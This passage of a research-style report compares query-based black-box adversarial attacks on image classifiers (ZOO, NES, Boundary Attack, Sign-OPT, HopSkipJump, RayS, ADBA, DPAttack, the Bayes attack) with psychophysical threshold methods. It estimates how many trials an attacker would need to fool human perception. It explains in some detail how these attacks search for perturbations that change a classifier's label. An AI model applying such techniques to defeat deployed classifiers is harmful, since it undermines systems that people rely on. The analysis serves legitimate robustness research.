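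Each person did the task with three methods. QUEST+ used 64 trials. The method of constant stimuli, which presents a fixed set of strengths in random order, used 180 to 184. The staircase method mixed three one-up one-down staircases with different starting points and averaged 76, 108 and 115 trials in the three experiments. QUEST+ used about a third as many trials as constant stimuli and 16% to 44% fewer than the staircases.

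For disk size, the 50% points from QUEST+ and constant stimuli had a correlation of 0.85 across people. The correlation was 0.69 for tilt and 0.25 for judging which patch came first. Correlations can be low even when errors are small, if people's true thresholds are similar. The size of the disagreement between methods is more useful to an attacker. In the disk experiment, the range expected to contain 95% of the differences between two methods was 0.17 to 0.21 degrees of visual angle wide.

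If the two methods contributed equally to these differences and their errors were independent, each had a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04 degrees. The test disks ranged from 1.2 to 2 degrees. Bisecting that range three times would leave an interval of 0.1 degrees, and its midpoint would have an error of about 0.03 degrees. So 64 or more human trials located the boundary about as precisely as three noise-free queries would. Some of the disagreement may also come from real changes in the observer between blocks, though the average 50% points stayed stable over the hour.

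Simulations by Livesey and Livesey suggest a similar ratio of noisy trials to noiseless queries. The simulations applied the psi method to a task in which a person must press a key quickly, but hold back if a stop signal follows. The method estimated the stop-signal delay at which the person manages to hold back half the time. With a starting range of 500 milliseconds, its average error was about 12 milliseconds after 30 trials and 10 after 100. Noiseless bisection of the same range would reach an average error of 16 milliseconds in three queries and 8 in four.

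An ordinary staircase was about as accurate on average in these simulations, but its early estimates were biased towards its starting point. The same bias probably occurred with fifty students who completed 40 trials with each adaptive method and 240 with constant stimuli. The staircase started at 60 milliseconds and gave an average estimate of 128, compared with 141 from constant stimuli and 136 and 139 from two versions of psi. After 30 trials, the estimates from all three adaptive methods correlated above 0.86 with those from constant stimuli.

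Researchers who need a reliable threshold usually collect more than the minimum number of trials. *Processing of translational, radial and rotational optic flow in older adults* capped QUEST at 64 trials for motion-perception thresholds. In Greene, Pandiyan and colleagues (2025), *Local variations in L/M ratio influence the detection and color naming*, two experienced observers reported whether they saw tiny flashes aimed at known spots on the retina. Each QUEST+ run had 25 trials, but Greene and colleagues ran two at once for each threshold, one starting at a low intensity and one at a high, and generally repeated the pair. A fifth of the trials used a random intensity instead of the one chosen by the algorithm, partly to keep the observer attentive.

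Each threshold took about 100 trials in total, so a session of 600 to 1,200 trials produced 6 to 12 thresholds. A full psychometric function would take 500 trials or more, at least five times as many as one of these thresholds.

### The price of noise

Information theory gives a lower limit on the number of trials that no choice of stimuli can get around. Suppose a two-choice answer is wrong with probability e, whichever side of the boundary the picture is on. One answer can then carry at most 1 − H(e) bits, where

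H(e) = −e · log₂ e − (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e).

An answer that is right 75% of the time gives at most 0.19 bit of information, which is 1 minus H(0.25), or 0.81. Locating a boundary to one part in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so it needs at least 53 such answers, compared with 10 queries to a classifier. Twenty line searches need at least about 1,060 trials, compared with 200 queries. At 750 trials an hour, the trials take nearly an hour and a half, while the queries take a few seconds.

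This calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that the observer is equally reliable everywhere. In fact answers get closer to chance as the search closes in on the boundary. With the psychometric function from the example, in which the odds of answering "cat" triple every 10 units, the cost per bit rises steeply:

| Distance from the boundary | Answers on the correct side | Maximum bits per answer | Minimum trials per bit |
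|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 10 units | 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 4 units | 61% | 0.034 | 29 |
| 1 unit | 53% | 0.002 | 460 |

The first steps of the search therefore take few trials even with a person, but the last ones take a great many. With this psychometric function, the standard error of the estimated threshold after n trials is at best about 18/√n units, even if every trial is placed right at the boundary. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many trials, whereas bisection needs only one more query.

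With 64 trials the error is about 2.3 units on a line 64 units long, again about what three noise-free queries would give. Reducing the error to one part in 1,000 would take about 85,000 trials, nearly three times as many as anyone completed in a year for Allen and colleagues. The number depends on how steep the observer's curve is, but even a curve twice as steep would require about 21,000 trials, a quarter as many.

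An attacker rarely needs such precision from a person. People give mixed answers across a band of perturbation strengths around the boundary, and an estimate within a few units is enough to tell whether a perturbation is roughly within the permitted size. At 64 trials per search, 20 searches take 1,280 trials, and the full human-scale budget of 10,000 trials allows about 156 searches. At Greene and colleagues' 100 trials per threshold, 20 searches take 2,000 trials, and the full budget allows 100 searches. These searches are much coarser than those run on a classifier, so they could miss small differences between directions that an attack on a network would detect easily.

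Better algorithms are unlikely to reduce the number of trials needed by much. Huang and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated experiments to choose the next stimulus. It estimated threshold and steepness about as well as QUEST+ and a version of psi, but no better. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, found the same over 30 simulated yes/no trials.

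Zhao and colleagues reduced the error by giving their network data from five earlier simulated participants who resembled the current one. The advantage appeared from the second trial and shrank towards the end. In an attack, results from directions already tested on the same observer might similarly save some of the early trials. But the early stage needs few trials anyway, and the many needed near the boundary would remain.

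A staircase is in effect bisection adapted to noisy answers, and it can do the line-search part of an attack on a person. In all of these experiments, however, the experimenter had already chosen the line, such as the diameter of a disk, the tilt of a patch or the delay of a signal. An attacker has to choose a direction in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and even QUEST+, which can vary several stimulus properties at once, does not scale well beyond four, according to *Bayesian adaptive estimation of high-dimensional psychometric functions*.

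## Finding the direction of a small perturbation in many dimensions

Choosing the direction takes most of the queries in a hard-label attack, because there are so many directions. Attacks on networks need far fewer queries now than in 2017, but an attacker who starts with no idea of the right direction still needs thousands, for simple geometric reasons.

### From millions of queries to thousands

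*ZOO*, by Pin-Yu Chen, Huan Zhang and colleagues (2017), describes an early score-based attack. The attacker adds 0.0001 to one of the numbers that make up the picture and records the confidence scores, then subtracts 0.0001 from the original value and records the scores again. The difference shows how strongly that number affects the scores. Repeating this for every number would give the full gradient, which a white-box attacker gets from one computation. Chen and colleagues attacked a network that takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers, so a single gradient would take 536,406 queries. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it would take 301,056.

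ZOO measures only part of the gradient at each step. It picks 128 coordinates, measures their effects, changes them together and moves on to another 128. With 1,500 batches per picture, or 384,000 queries, it changed the label of 88.9% of 150 pictures, with an average perturbation of ℓ2 size 1.20. A white-box attack succeeded every time with an average size of 0.37. ZOO's result depended on restricting the perturbation to a coarse grid of 32 by 32 blocks. In a targeted attack on one difficult picture, a bagel that the network was to label a grand piano, the first success came after 15,227 batches, or about 3.9 million queries.

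Ilyas and colleagues reduced the number of queries by altering every number in the picture at once. Their method, NES (natural evolution strategies), makes two copies of the picture, adds a random pattern to one and subtracts it from the other, and compares the target category's scores for the two copies. If the score is higher with the pattern added, the pattern points in a useful direction. A weighted average over many patterns gives a rough estimate of the gradient, and the attacker takes a step along it before estimating again. With a limit of L queries and N queries per estimate, the attack can take L/N steps. Ilyas and colleagues state that NES needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than methods like ZOO, which would mean thousands or tens of thousands instead of millions.

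Both methods need scores, but the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, needs only labels. It starts from a picture that already has the wrong label, such as random noise, or a photograph of the target category in a targeted attack. The attacker takes a small random step that keeps the distance to the original picture the same, then a small step towards the original. If the label is still wrong, the attacker keeps the new picture, and otherwise returns to the previous one. The attacker adjusts the step length so that about half of the random steps leave the label wrong.

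On ResNet-50, a widely used network for ImageNet photographs, the Boundary Attack took an average of 1.2 million queries per picture to settle on its final perturbation. Brendel and colleagues compare this with a white-box attack that needed 7 ordinary runs of the network and 37 gradient computations. Merely fooling the network takes fewer queries, because many of the 1.2 million are spent shrinking a perturbation that people already cannot see. In one targeted example, the attack started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved towards a picture of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people would plainly see a cat, but the network still classified the picture as a Dalmatian.

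*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* introduced the OPT attack, which searches for the direction v that minimises g(v), the distance to the boundary along v. To find out whether a slightly different direction is better, the attacker measures g for it by bisection, which can take tens of queries. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, saw that a single query is enough. Suppose the boundary along v is 20 units from the original picture. The attacker tilts v slightly and queries the picture 20 units out in the new direction. If the label there is wrong, the boundary must be nearer than 20 units, so the tilt helps. If the label is right, the opposite tilt should help. The attacker averages the results of 200 such queries, changes direction accordingly and only then runs a line search.

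Cheng and colleagues compared the three hard-label attacks on ResNet-50. The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation after each number of queries.

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 30,000 queries | 160,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 209.6 | 17.4 | 4.6 |
| OPT | 83.9 | 16.8 | 4.3 |
| Sign-OPT | 23.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

A white-box attack with full access to the same network produced an average perturbation of 1.5. Sign-OPT eventually matched this, but at 4,000 queries, well within the human-scale budget, its average perturbation was still about 15 times larger.

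### How HopSkipJump divides its queries

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) makes a similar improvement to the Boundary Attack. It uses random steps that lead back to the correct label, which the Boundary Attack discards, as evidence about which way the boundary faces.

Each round of the attack has three parts. The attacker first uses bisection to find a point on the boundary between the current wrongly labelled picture and the original. The attacker then tries many very short random steps from that point, adds up those that give the wrong label, and subtracts those that give the right one. The sum points roughly perpendicular to the boundary, into the region of wrong labels. Finally, the attacker moves the picture in that direction, halving the length of the move until the label is wrong, and starts the next round from there.

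On 100 ImageNet photographs classified by ResNet-50, the untargeted attack's median perturbation had an ℓ2 size of 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach 2.71. Targeted attacks were much harder, with median perturbations of 72, 39 and 11 at the same three budgets. On smaller pictures, Cheng and colleagues found HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT about equally efficient.

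Line search, the only part of HopSkipJump that a staircase could replace, uses a small share of the attack's queries. Chen and colleagues make 100·√t probes in round t and continue each line search until the range has shrunk by a factor of d^(3/2), where d is the number of values in the image. For d = 150,528, this factor is about 58 million, so each line search takes 26 queries. The first five rounds use 838 probes and 130 line-search queries, so line search accounts for 13% of the total, or 16% with the extra one at the end of the attack. After 50 rounds, or about 25,000 queries, the share is 5%. These percentages exclude the few queries that set the length of each move.

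Six searches for the boundary take 156 queries in an attack with 1,000, so replacing them with a staircase would save at most a sixth of the attack, even if the staircase took no trials. At 64 trials per search, the staircase would take 384 trials, making the attack longer, and would locate the boundary far less precisely.

The precision is a problem because HopSkipJump's probes are only 1/d as long as the distance between the original and the current picture. If that distance is 10, a probe changes a typical number in the picture by about 0.00000017. The smallest change a standard display can show is about 0.004, over 20,000 times more. A network accepts such inputs as lists of numbers, but an experimenter testing a person would need much longer probes.

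Chen and colleagues met a milder form of this difficulty with a classifier that labels many randomly altered copies of each picture and returns the most common label. The returned label varies near the boundary, and the attack was unstable until they stopped each line search at one part in 100. With 2,000 queries, the attack then succeeded on 93% of pictures within the ℓ2 limit. But the pictures were handwritten digits of only 784 pixels, so the attack had far fewer directions to search than in a colour photograph.

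### The cost of a direction when the boundary is flat

If the boundary is flat in the relevant region, geometry gives the number of probes an attacker needs to find a good direction. The following calculation, which is not a published result, assumes that the attacker starts exactly on the boundary, probes in independent random directions with no prior knowledge of the right one, and always gets a correct reply.

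If the boundary runs from east to west on a map, with "dog" to the south and "cat" to the north, the attacker wants to find north. A probe to the north-east returns "cat", so the attacker keeps that direction. A probe to the south-east returns "dog", so the attacker reverses it to get north-west. Adding north-east and north-west gives north, so the attacker has found the direction with two probes.

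In a space with many dimensions, d, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance. Let w be the direction perpendicular to the boundary, along which the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier lies. A random probe of length 1 has an average absolute component of √(2/(πd)) along w, which is 1/486 for d = 150,528.

After reversing the probes that returned "dog", all n of them have a positive component along w. These components add up to n·√(2/(πd)). The irrelevant parts point in different directions and largely cancel, so their total length grows only as √n. The cosine of the angle between the sum and w is therefore about

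cos = 1/√(1 + πd/(2n)).

With 1,000 probes, the useful part of the sum has length 2.1 and the irrelevant part has length 31.6, so the cosine is about 1/15. If the nearest point on the boundary is D units away, an attacker who moves along a direction with cosine c reaches the boundary after D/c units, so the resulting perturbation is about 15 times larger than it needs to be.

For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the perturbation is about 15 times the smallest possible one after 1,000 probes, 6.4 times after 6,000 and 1.1 times after one million. If an experimenter allows perturbations up to an ℓ2 size of 30, the limit Gaziv and colleagues used, an attack with 1,000 perfect answers would succeed only if the nearest boundary were less than 2 units from the original picture. With 10,000, the boundary could be 6 units away, but nobody knows how close a person's nearest boundary is.

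*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the average squared cosine when all n probes are perpendicular to one another: (2(n − 1)/π + 1)/d. With 1,000 probes this also gives a factor of 15.4, and with 6,000 it gives 6.3. Perpendicular probes are noticeably better only when n is a large fraction of d.

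HopSkipJump spreads its probes over many rounds, and each round adds a new estimate to the existing direction, so the earlier probes still contribute. On a flat boundary, its first five rounds would give a factor of about 18, close to the 17 from a single batch of 838 probes.

Measured perturbations shrink faster than the formula predicts. Between 1,000 and 20,000 probes, the predicted factor falls from 15.4 to 3.6, or about fourfold. Over the same range of queries, Chen and colleagues' median untargeted perturbation became almost 12 times smaller, and their median targeted one 6.6 times smaller. Real boundaries curve, and there may be several wrong categories nearby, so an attacker can probably move to parts of the boundary that are closer than the starting point suggested. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why the early stages take so many queries than for predicting results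 on a particular network.

### When some answers are wrong

An occasional wrong answer does limited damage to this method. If each answer is wrong with a fixed probability p, a share p of the probes enter the sum with the wrong sign. The useful part of the sum shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p, while the irrelevant part stays the same length. To get the same cosine, the attacker has to increase n by a factor of

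1/(1 − 2p)².

When a quarter of the answers are wrong (p = 0.25), four times as many are needed to get the same result. With 1,000 such answers, the perturbation is about 31 times larger than necessary, the same as with 250 answers that are all correct.

But assuming a fixed error rate makes the task look easier than it would be with people, who make more errors near the boundary. Even a long random probe stays very close to the boundary, because only about 1/388 of its length points across the boundary. A probe with an ℓ2 size of 30 typically moves the picture 0.08 units towards "cat" or "dog". For the observer in the earlier examples, the odds of answering "cat" triple with every 10 units. If that rate applies to movement straight across the boundary, this observer would answer correctly on about 50.2% of trials.

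Under these assumptions, almost all of the signal is lost, so the experimenter would need about 35,000 trials for each noise-free probe, or 35 million trials to match 1,000 queries to a network. An observer ten times as sensitive would still need about 350 trials per probe. This is consistent with Gaziv and colleagues' estimate that people's reports are stable under random perturbations of this size, although they started from ordinary pictures rather than pictures on a person's boundary.

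The direction search is much harder to carry out on a person than the line search. In a line search, the experimenter can test pictures well to either side of the boundary, where the answers are fairly reliable. The experimenter can't do this with random probes in 150,528 dimensions, because they don't know which direction leads across the boundary.

### Why cleverer questions help little

Psychophysicists save trials by choosing each stimulus based on earlier answers. An attacker could choose probes the same way, but could gain little from it without knowing anything about the direction in advance. This follows from a second calculation, also unpublished, which assumes a flat boundary, a direction w that is equally likely to point anywhere, and one picture per question.

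On a flat boundary, the answer to a query depends only on how far the picture has moved along w. To be generous, let each reply give this distance exactly instead of just "cat" or "dog". After n queries, the attacker knows the components of w along at most n directions, and knows nothing about how the rest of w divides among the other d − n. The best guess is to use the known part and ignore everything else. On average, n directions out of d contain a share n/d of the squared length of w, so the root-mean-square cosine cannot exceed

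√(n/d).

Choosing each query based on earlier replies does not raise this limit. Whatever those replies were, every untested direction is equally likely to contain a large component of w, so the attacker has no reason to choose one over another. For a picture with d = 150,528, the perturbation found with 1,000 queries is still about 12 times larger than necessary, compared with about 15 times for random yes/no probes (see table).

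| Answers | Random probes, all answers correct | Random probes, 25% of answers wrong | Limit for any choice of probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49 | 97 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 31 | 12 |
| 6,000 | 6.4 | 13 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Better analysis of the answers doesn't seem to help much either. Cheng and colleagues tested a variant of Sign-OPT that uses a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points, to look for a direction consistent with every probe instead of averaging them. The two versions needed a similar number of queries in all their tests.

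Recent attacks that search over directions, often called ray searches, follow the same pattern. Xu and colleagues added momentum to Sign-OPT to create ARS-OPT, which keeps a running record of earlier changes in direction, uses it to predict where the search is heading, and probes there instead of at the current direction. If the boundary distance is a smooth, bowl-shaped function of direction, the remaining error of an idealised version of ARS-OPT shrinks as 1/T² after T rounds. The corresponding rate for Sign-OPT is (ln T)/T.

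How much momentum helped in practice depended on the network and the type of attack. Xu and colleagues attacked two networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs each. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, the average perturbation after 2,000 queries was 46.6 for ARS-OPT and 48.2 for Sign-OPT, but after 10,000 queries Sign-OPT's was slightly smaller, at 8.8 compared with 9.3. On the Swin Transformer, ARS-OPT's average was smaller both after 2,000 queries (41.9 compared with 53.4) and after 10,000 (7.2 compared with 9.9). In targeted attacks with 20,000 queries, ARS-OPT averaged 12.7 on Inception-v4 and 7.0 on the Swin Transformer, while Sign-OPT averaged 16.3 and 20.0.

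Information from outside the target helped much more at small budgets. When Xu and colleagues supplied directions computed on two surrogate models, the average untargeted perturbation after 2,000 queries fell to 9.9 on Inception-v4 and 12.7 on the Swin Transformer. This is to be expected, because the √(n/d) limit applies only to an attacker with no prior knowledge.

The limit applies when each answer tests one direction, so a question about several pictures can beat it. Suppose that an observer sees eight randomly altered versions of a dog picture and picks the one most like a cat. Without noise, each pick would be worth about 3.6 yes/no probes, and 1,000 picks would reduce the factor from 15 to about 8. But a real observer's judgments are noisy, and eight random perturbations of size 30 differ by only a fraction of a unit in how far they move the picture towards "cat", so the observer would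 be picking almost at random.

In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012), Kevin Jamieson, Robert Nowak and Benjamin Recht studied algorithms that look for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by asking which of two points is lower. They gave comparisons by human subjects as a possible use. They proved that, for any such algorithm, the number of comparisons needed to reach a given accuracy grows at least in proportion to the number of dimensions. The flat-boundary calculation scales the same way, because keeping √(n/d) constant requires n to grow in proportion to d. But boundary distance need not be a bowl-shaped function of direction, so the theorem does not directly cover attacks on classifiers.

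Grzegorz Głuch and Rüdiger Urbanke asked in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) how many queries an attacker needs to do about as well against a classifier as the best white-box attack. Their lower bound depends on the entropy of the decision boundaries that training could have produced, which measures how varied those boundaries are. If training could have led to many very different boundaries, the attacker has to learn more about the one in use. They worked out the bound for two learning algorithms on artificial tasks, so it gives no figure for a large image classifier or a person.

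An attacker needs far fewer answers when the right direction is sparse, meaning that only a few of its components are nonzero. One-bit compressed sensing is the study of how to recover such directions from yes/no answers. Yaniv Plan and Roman Vershynin showed in 2013 that if only s of d components are nonzero, the number of answers needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to s·log(d/s), even if the attacker doesn't know which components those are. For s = 100 and d = 150,528, s·log(d/s) is about 730, using the natural logarithm. The number of answers needed is a multiple of this that depends on the accuracy required.

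Their method also works when answers are wrong at random with a probability of almost one half, although the number of answers needed rises steeply as the error rate approaches one half. It is difficult to find a description of the picture in which the right direction is sparse. Perturbations with a small ℓ2 size usually change nearly every pixel slightly, so they are not sparse in the pixels. They may be closer to sparse in other descriptions, such as a sum of coarse and fine patterns.

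### What confidence scores add

At a flat boundary, confidence scores save surprisingly few queries. A score-based attacker can in principle read off a probe's component along w exactly, as the calculation of the limit assumed. Scores would reduce the factor at 1,000 queries from about 15 to about 12, and an attacker with yes/no answers would need π/2, or about 1.6, times as many queries to match that. A yes/no answer gives only the sign of the component, but with random probes its size varies only moderately, so the sign contains most of the useful information. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht similarly found that when measurements are noisy, comparisons allow the same rate of progress as numerical function values.

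Away from the boundary, score-based attackers have a large advantage over hard-label attackers. If a picture is 2 units from the nearest boundary, a random perturbation would typically need a length of about 776 to move it 2 units toward that boundary, but no two pictures of this format can be more than about 388 apart. If the boundary is flat, almost every random query around the original picture therefore returns the same label, and a hard-label attacker learns almost nothing. The score, however, changes slightly with every query, so a score-based attacker can start at the original picture and improve the perturbation while it is still small.

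The hard-label attacker instead has to start from a point on the wrong side of the boundary, which can be very far from the original. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, the Boundary Attack's average distance after 4,000 queries was 210, greater than the typical distance of 130 between two unrelated photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute score from labels. They add many small random perturbations to the current picture and count how often the classifier returns the target category. This count rises gradually as the picture moves deeper into the target region, so NES can use it like a confidence score. But each count takes many queries, and it is informative only when some of the perturbed copies get the target label and others don't. The attack therefore starts from a photograph of the target category and gradually blends in the original.

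The proportion of "cat" answers that a person gives over repeated presentations of one picture already behaves like such a count, but estimating it precisely takes many trials. With 100 presentations, its standard error is 5 percentage points, while a random probe of size 30 typically shifts it by about 0.2 percentage points for the observer in the example. Confidence ratings would also need a very large number of trials to reveal a shift that small, because the observer's ratings of a single picture vary far more than that between presentations.

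## Searching fewer dimensions

The number of queries an attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of dimensions searched, so the main way to reduce queries is to search fewer dimensions than the 150,528 in a full image. The attacker assumes that some small family of perturbations, such as patterns made of broad patches of colour, contains a good one, and searches only that family. Psychophysicists make similar assumptions when they measure how perception depends on several stimulus properties at once, and some of their software uses the same statistical model as one attack on neural networks.

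### Low frequencies and the Bayes attack

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad undulations of light and dark (low frequencies) to stripes a pixel or two wide. The Bayes attack, by Shukla and colleagues, searches only perturbations made of low frequencies. Its largest version uses 18 by 18 wave patterns in each of three colour channels, or 972 coordinates, 155 times fewer than the full picture has. Under an ℓ∞ limit on perturbation size, the attack instead searches coarse pictures made of an 18 by 18 grid of coloured squares, enlarged so that each square covers about 12 by 12 pixels.

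The attack starts by querying five random perturbations from this family. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of every untested query and the uncertainty of each prediction. Similar perturbations get similar predictions, and the uncertainty grows with distance from the perturbations already tested. The attack uses the predictions and uncertainties to calculate each perturbation's expected improvement, the amount by which it should beat the best result so far, and picks the perturbation with the largest value. It shrinks that perturbation to the permitted size if necessary, converts it to a full-size pattern, adds it to the picture and queries the result. The attack succeeds if the label changes; otherwise, it updates the Gaussian process and picks again.

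Every query before the first success returns the same unchanged label, so the Gaussian process cannot predict which changes bring the attack closer to success. Its uncertainty still steers the attack away from perturbations close to those that have failed, so the guesses are well spread. A thousand guesses cannot cover a space of 972 dimensions, so the attack works only if a fair share of the perturbations in that space fool the network. This is often true of ResNet-50, where successful attacks at an ℓ2 limit of 20 needed only about 55 queries on average.

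To test whether low frequencies matter, Shukla and colleagues replaced the wave patterns with the same number of random ones. The attack then succeeded on 33% of pictures, compared with 64% to 67% for different sets of low frequencies. Low frequencies therefore roughly doubled the success rate, but for a third of the pictures the attack needed no useful assumption about direction. People seem much harder to fool by guessing, since Gaziv and colleagues estimated that random perturbations of up to size 30 leave people's category reports stable. The Bayes attack might use its entire budget on a person without ever changing their answer.

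The restriction also helped less with small perturbations. Shukla and colleagues confined Sign-OPT, which normally searches the full image, to low frequencies. Its success rate on ResNet-50 rose from 44% to 56% at a perturbation limit of 20, but stayed at 14% at a limit of 5.

### Flipping signs in blocks

Three other attacks simplify the search by changing every color value in the image by the same amount. Effective perturbations under an ℓ∞ limit often change every value by the maximum allowed, so the attacker only has to decide whether each value goes up or down. A direction is then a list of 150,528 plus and minus signs. There are far too many such lists to try them all, so the attacks flip whole blocks of signs at once.

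Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu introduced the first of these attacks, RayS, in 2020. It starts with a plus sign everywhere, which brightens the whole picture, and finds the boundary along that direction by bisection. It then flips the signs in each half of the list in turn, keeping a flip only if it brings the boundary nearer. After that it does the same with quarters, eighths and so on. With a picture of only eight numbers, a search might start like this:

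| Direction | Distance to the boundary | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| + + + + + + + + | 0.30 | Starting direction |
| − − − − + + + + | 0.22 | Keep |
| − − − − − − − − | 0.27 | Reject |
| + + − − + + + + | 0.25 | Reject |
| − − + + + + + + | 0.18 | Keep |

For a full-size picture, the first nine levels contain 1,022 flips, and each block at the ninth level is 294 numbers long. RayS makes good progress with large blocks because networks' gradients tend to have the same sign at neighbouring pixels.

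Measuring each distance by bisection takes many queries. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, found that RayS needed about 10 queries per direction to locate the boundary to within 0.001. Their attack only determines which of two directions has the nearer boundary. It flips a different block in each direction and queries both at the same strength. If only one picture changes the label, its direction has the nearer boundary.

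The attack first tests both directions at the lowest strength that has fooled the network so far. If neither works, it discards both after two queries. If both work, it tries a lower strength, and if neither works there, it raises the strength again. It stops when only one direction works, or when the remaining range of strengths is so small that the choice of direction hardly matters.

A good choice of strength saves queries. Let a be the probability that a direction's boundary lies below the test strength. If the two boundaries are independent, the probability that the test separates them is

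2a(1 − a),

which is highest, at one half, when a = 0.5. The best strength is therefore the median of the likely boundary distances. The chance of success on each attempt is then one half, so a comparison takes two attempts, or four queries, on average. When Wang and colleagues tested this version on six networks, it averaged 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison. A simpler version that always tries the midpoint of the range averaged 4.3 to 4.8.

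This comparison would be much less reliable with a person. Suppose the boundaries along two directions are 20 and 24 units away, and the experimenter tests both at 22. The observer in the earlier examples, whose odds of answering "cat" triple every 10 units, would answer "cat" 55% of the time for the nearer boundary and 45% of the time for the farther one. In about half of the attempts, both pictures would get the same answer. When the answers differed, they would correctly indicate which boundary was nearer only 61% of the time.

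ADBA also treats the lowest strength that has worked so far as a record that new directions must beat. This observer answers "cat" a quarter of the time when a picture is still 10 units short of the boundary, and one such answer could set a falsely low record that better directions would fail to beat. The experimenter would therefore have to retest each direction that set a record, which would use up much of the saving.

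### Starting from the picture's own frequencies

DPAttack, by Liu and colleagues, replaces the all-plus start with a pattern based on the picture. The attacker separates the picture's brightness from its colour, divides the picture into square blocks 4, 8 or 16 pixels wide, and expresses each block as a sum of waves. The attacker measures how much each wave's strength varies between blocks, then combines random waves that vary by the same amounts into a full-size pattern and keeps only the sign of each number in it.

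This step uses no queries, but choosing the best block size takes about 15, or 25 with an adversarially trained network. The attack also tries a pattern of coloured squares and starts from whichever pattern has the nearer boundary.

Liu and colleagues measured the distance to ResNet-50's decision boundary along different starting directions. The average ℓ2 distance was 28.9 for the frequency-based pattern, 49.4 for random noise, 55.2 towards a photograph from another category and 147.8 for the all-plus start of RayS. Even before refinement, the frequency-based pattern therefore changes the network's label at an average size of about 30, the limit Gaziv and colleagues used for people.

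The attack then refines the pattern in a similar way to ADBA, but it never splits a run of neighbouring numbers with the same sign. With blocks 16 pixels wide, there are about 6,000 runs to flip instead of 150,528 signs. Blocks 8 and 4 pixels wide give about 11,000 and 20,000. When only one direction in a pair works, DPAttack stores it and compares it with later winners.

The starting pattern is useful if a network is most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most within a photograph. To check this, Liu and colleagues added noise to one frequency at a time in 1,000 photographs and measured how much each network's loss, or prediction error, increased. The table shows how this sensitivity correlated with the variation in the unaltered photographs for each of three networks.

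| Network | Brightness | First colour channel | Second colour channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-50 | 0.70 | −0.17 | −0.41 |

The assumption that a photograph's own frequencies indicate a network's weaknesses fits ViT-B-32 well and the other two networks only in part. ResNet-50's sensitivity shows no detectable match to the photograph's frequencies in brightness, although all three networks were much more sensitive to brightness than to colour. The adversarially trained network's sensitivity matches them only in brightness.

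These attacks also don't find the most effective perturbation. Liu and colleagues found that the signs of the strongest 2% of gradient components changed at almost every pixel in convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, and about every two pixels in vision transformers such as ViT-B-32. A perturbation made of large blocks cannot match such a fine pattern, but it can still succeed because an attack on an undefended network doesn't need to match it closely. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which matching the signs of the strongest 20% to 30% of components was enough to fool networks on more than 70% of pictures.

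### Measuring thresholds in several dimensions

Psychophysicists face the same growth in dimensions when a threshold depends on several properties. How faint a striped pattern a person can see depends on the pattern's size, position, stripe width and speed. Eight properties with 10 values each would give 100 million combinations, which is too many to test, so the experimenter has to assume some relationship between them, usually that similar stimuli have similar thresholds.

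AEPsych, an open-source package that Owen and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes this assumption by using a Gaussian process, the same kind of model as the Bayes attack. It predicts the probability of a correct answer for every stimulus and uses those predictions to choose the next one. But the Bayes attack stops at the first perturbation that works, while a threshold experiment has to find the entire surface that separates stimuli people usually detect from those they usually miss.

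*Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) compared rules for choosing the next stimulus. A simple rule, the straddle, favours stimuli close to the estimated threshold with uncertain predictions. Local look-ahead rules calculate how much an answer would reduce uncertainty about the tested stimulus, while global ones calculate how it would change the estimates for all stimuli. One global rule, expected absolute volume change (EAVC), picks the stimulus whose answer should most change the estimated share of stimuli below threshold.

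Look-ahead rules require evaluating both possible answers at every candidate stimulus, which could take too long during an experiment. Letham and colleagues derived an exact formula for how a yes/no answer would change the probability that any stimulus is below threshold. With this formula, choosing the next stimulus generally took under a second.

In simulations with two stimulus properties, every adaptive rule did better than a fixed list of evenly spread stimuli. With eight, EAVC and another global rule did best, while the straddle and the local rules only matched the fixed list or did worse. The local rules spent most trials at the edges of the stimulus range, where predictions are uncertain but an answer gives little information about the rest of the range. In a test with six properties, 99% of one local rule's trials were near an edge, compared with 55% for EAVC and 47% for the fixed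 list.

The same could happen in an attack on a person. Even in eight dimensions, a poor adaptive rule can waste more trials than a non-adaptive one, and the Bayes attack searches up to 972 dimensions. Letham and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to the noise in yes/no answers. At a threshold of 75% correct, the standard deviation of a single answer is 0.43, almost as large as the 0.5 difference between guessing (50% correct) and perfect performance.

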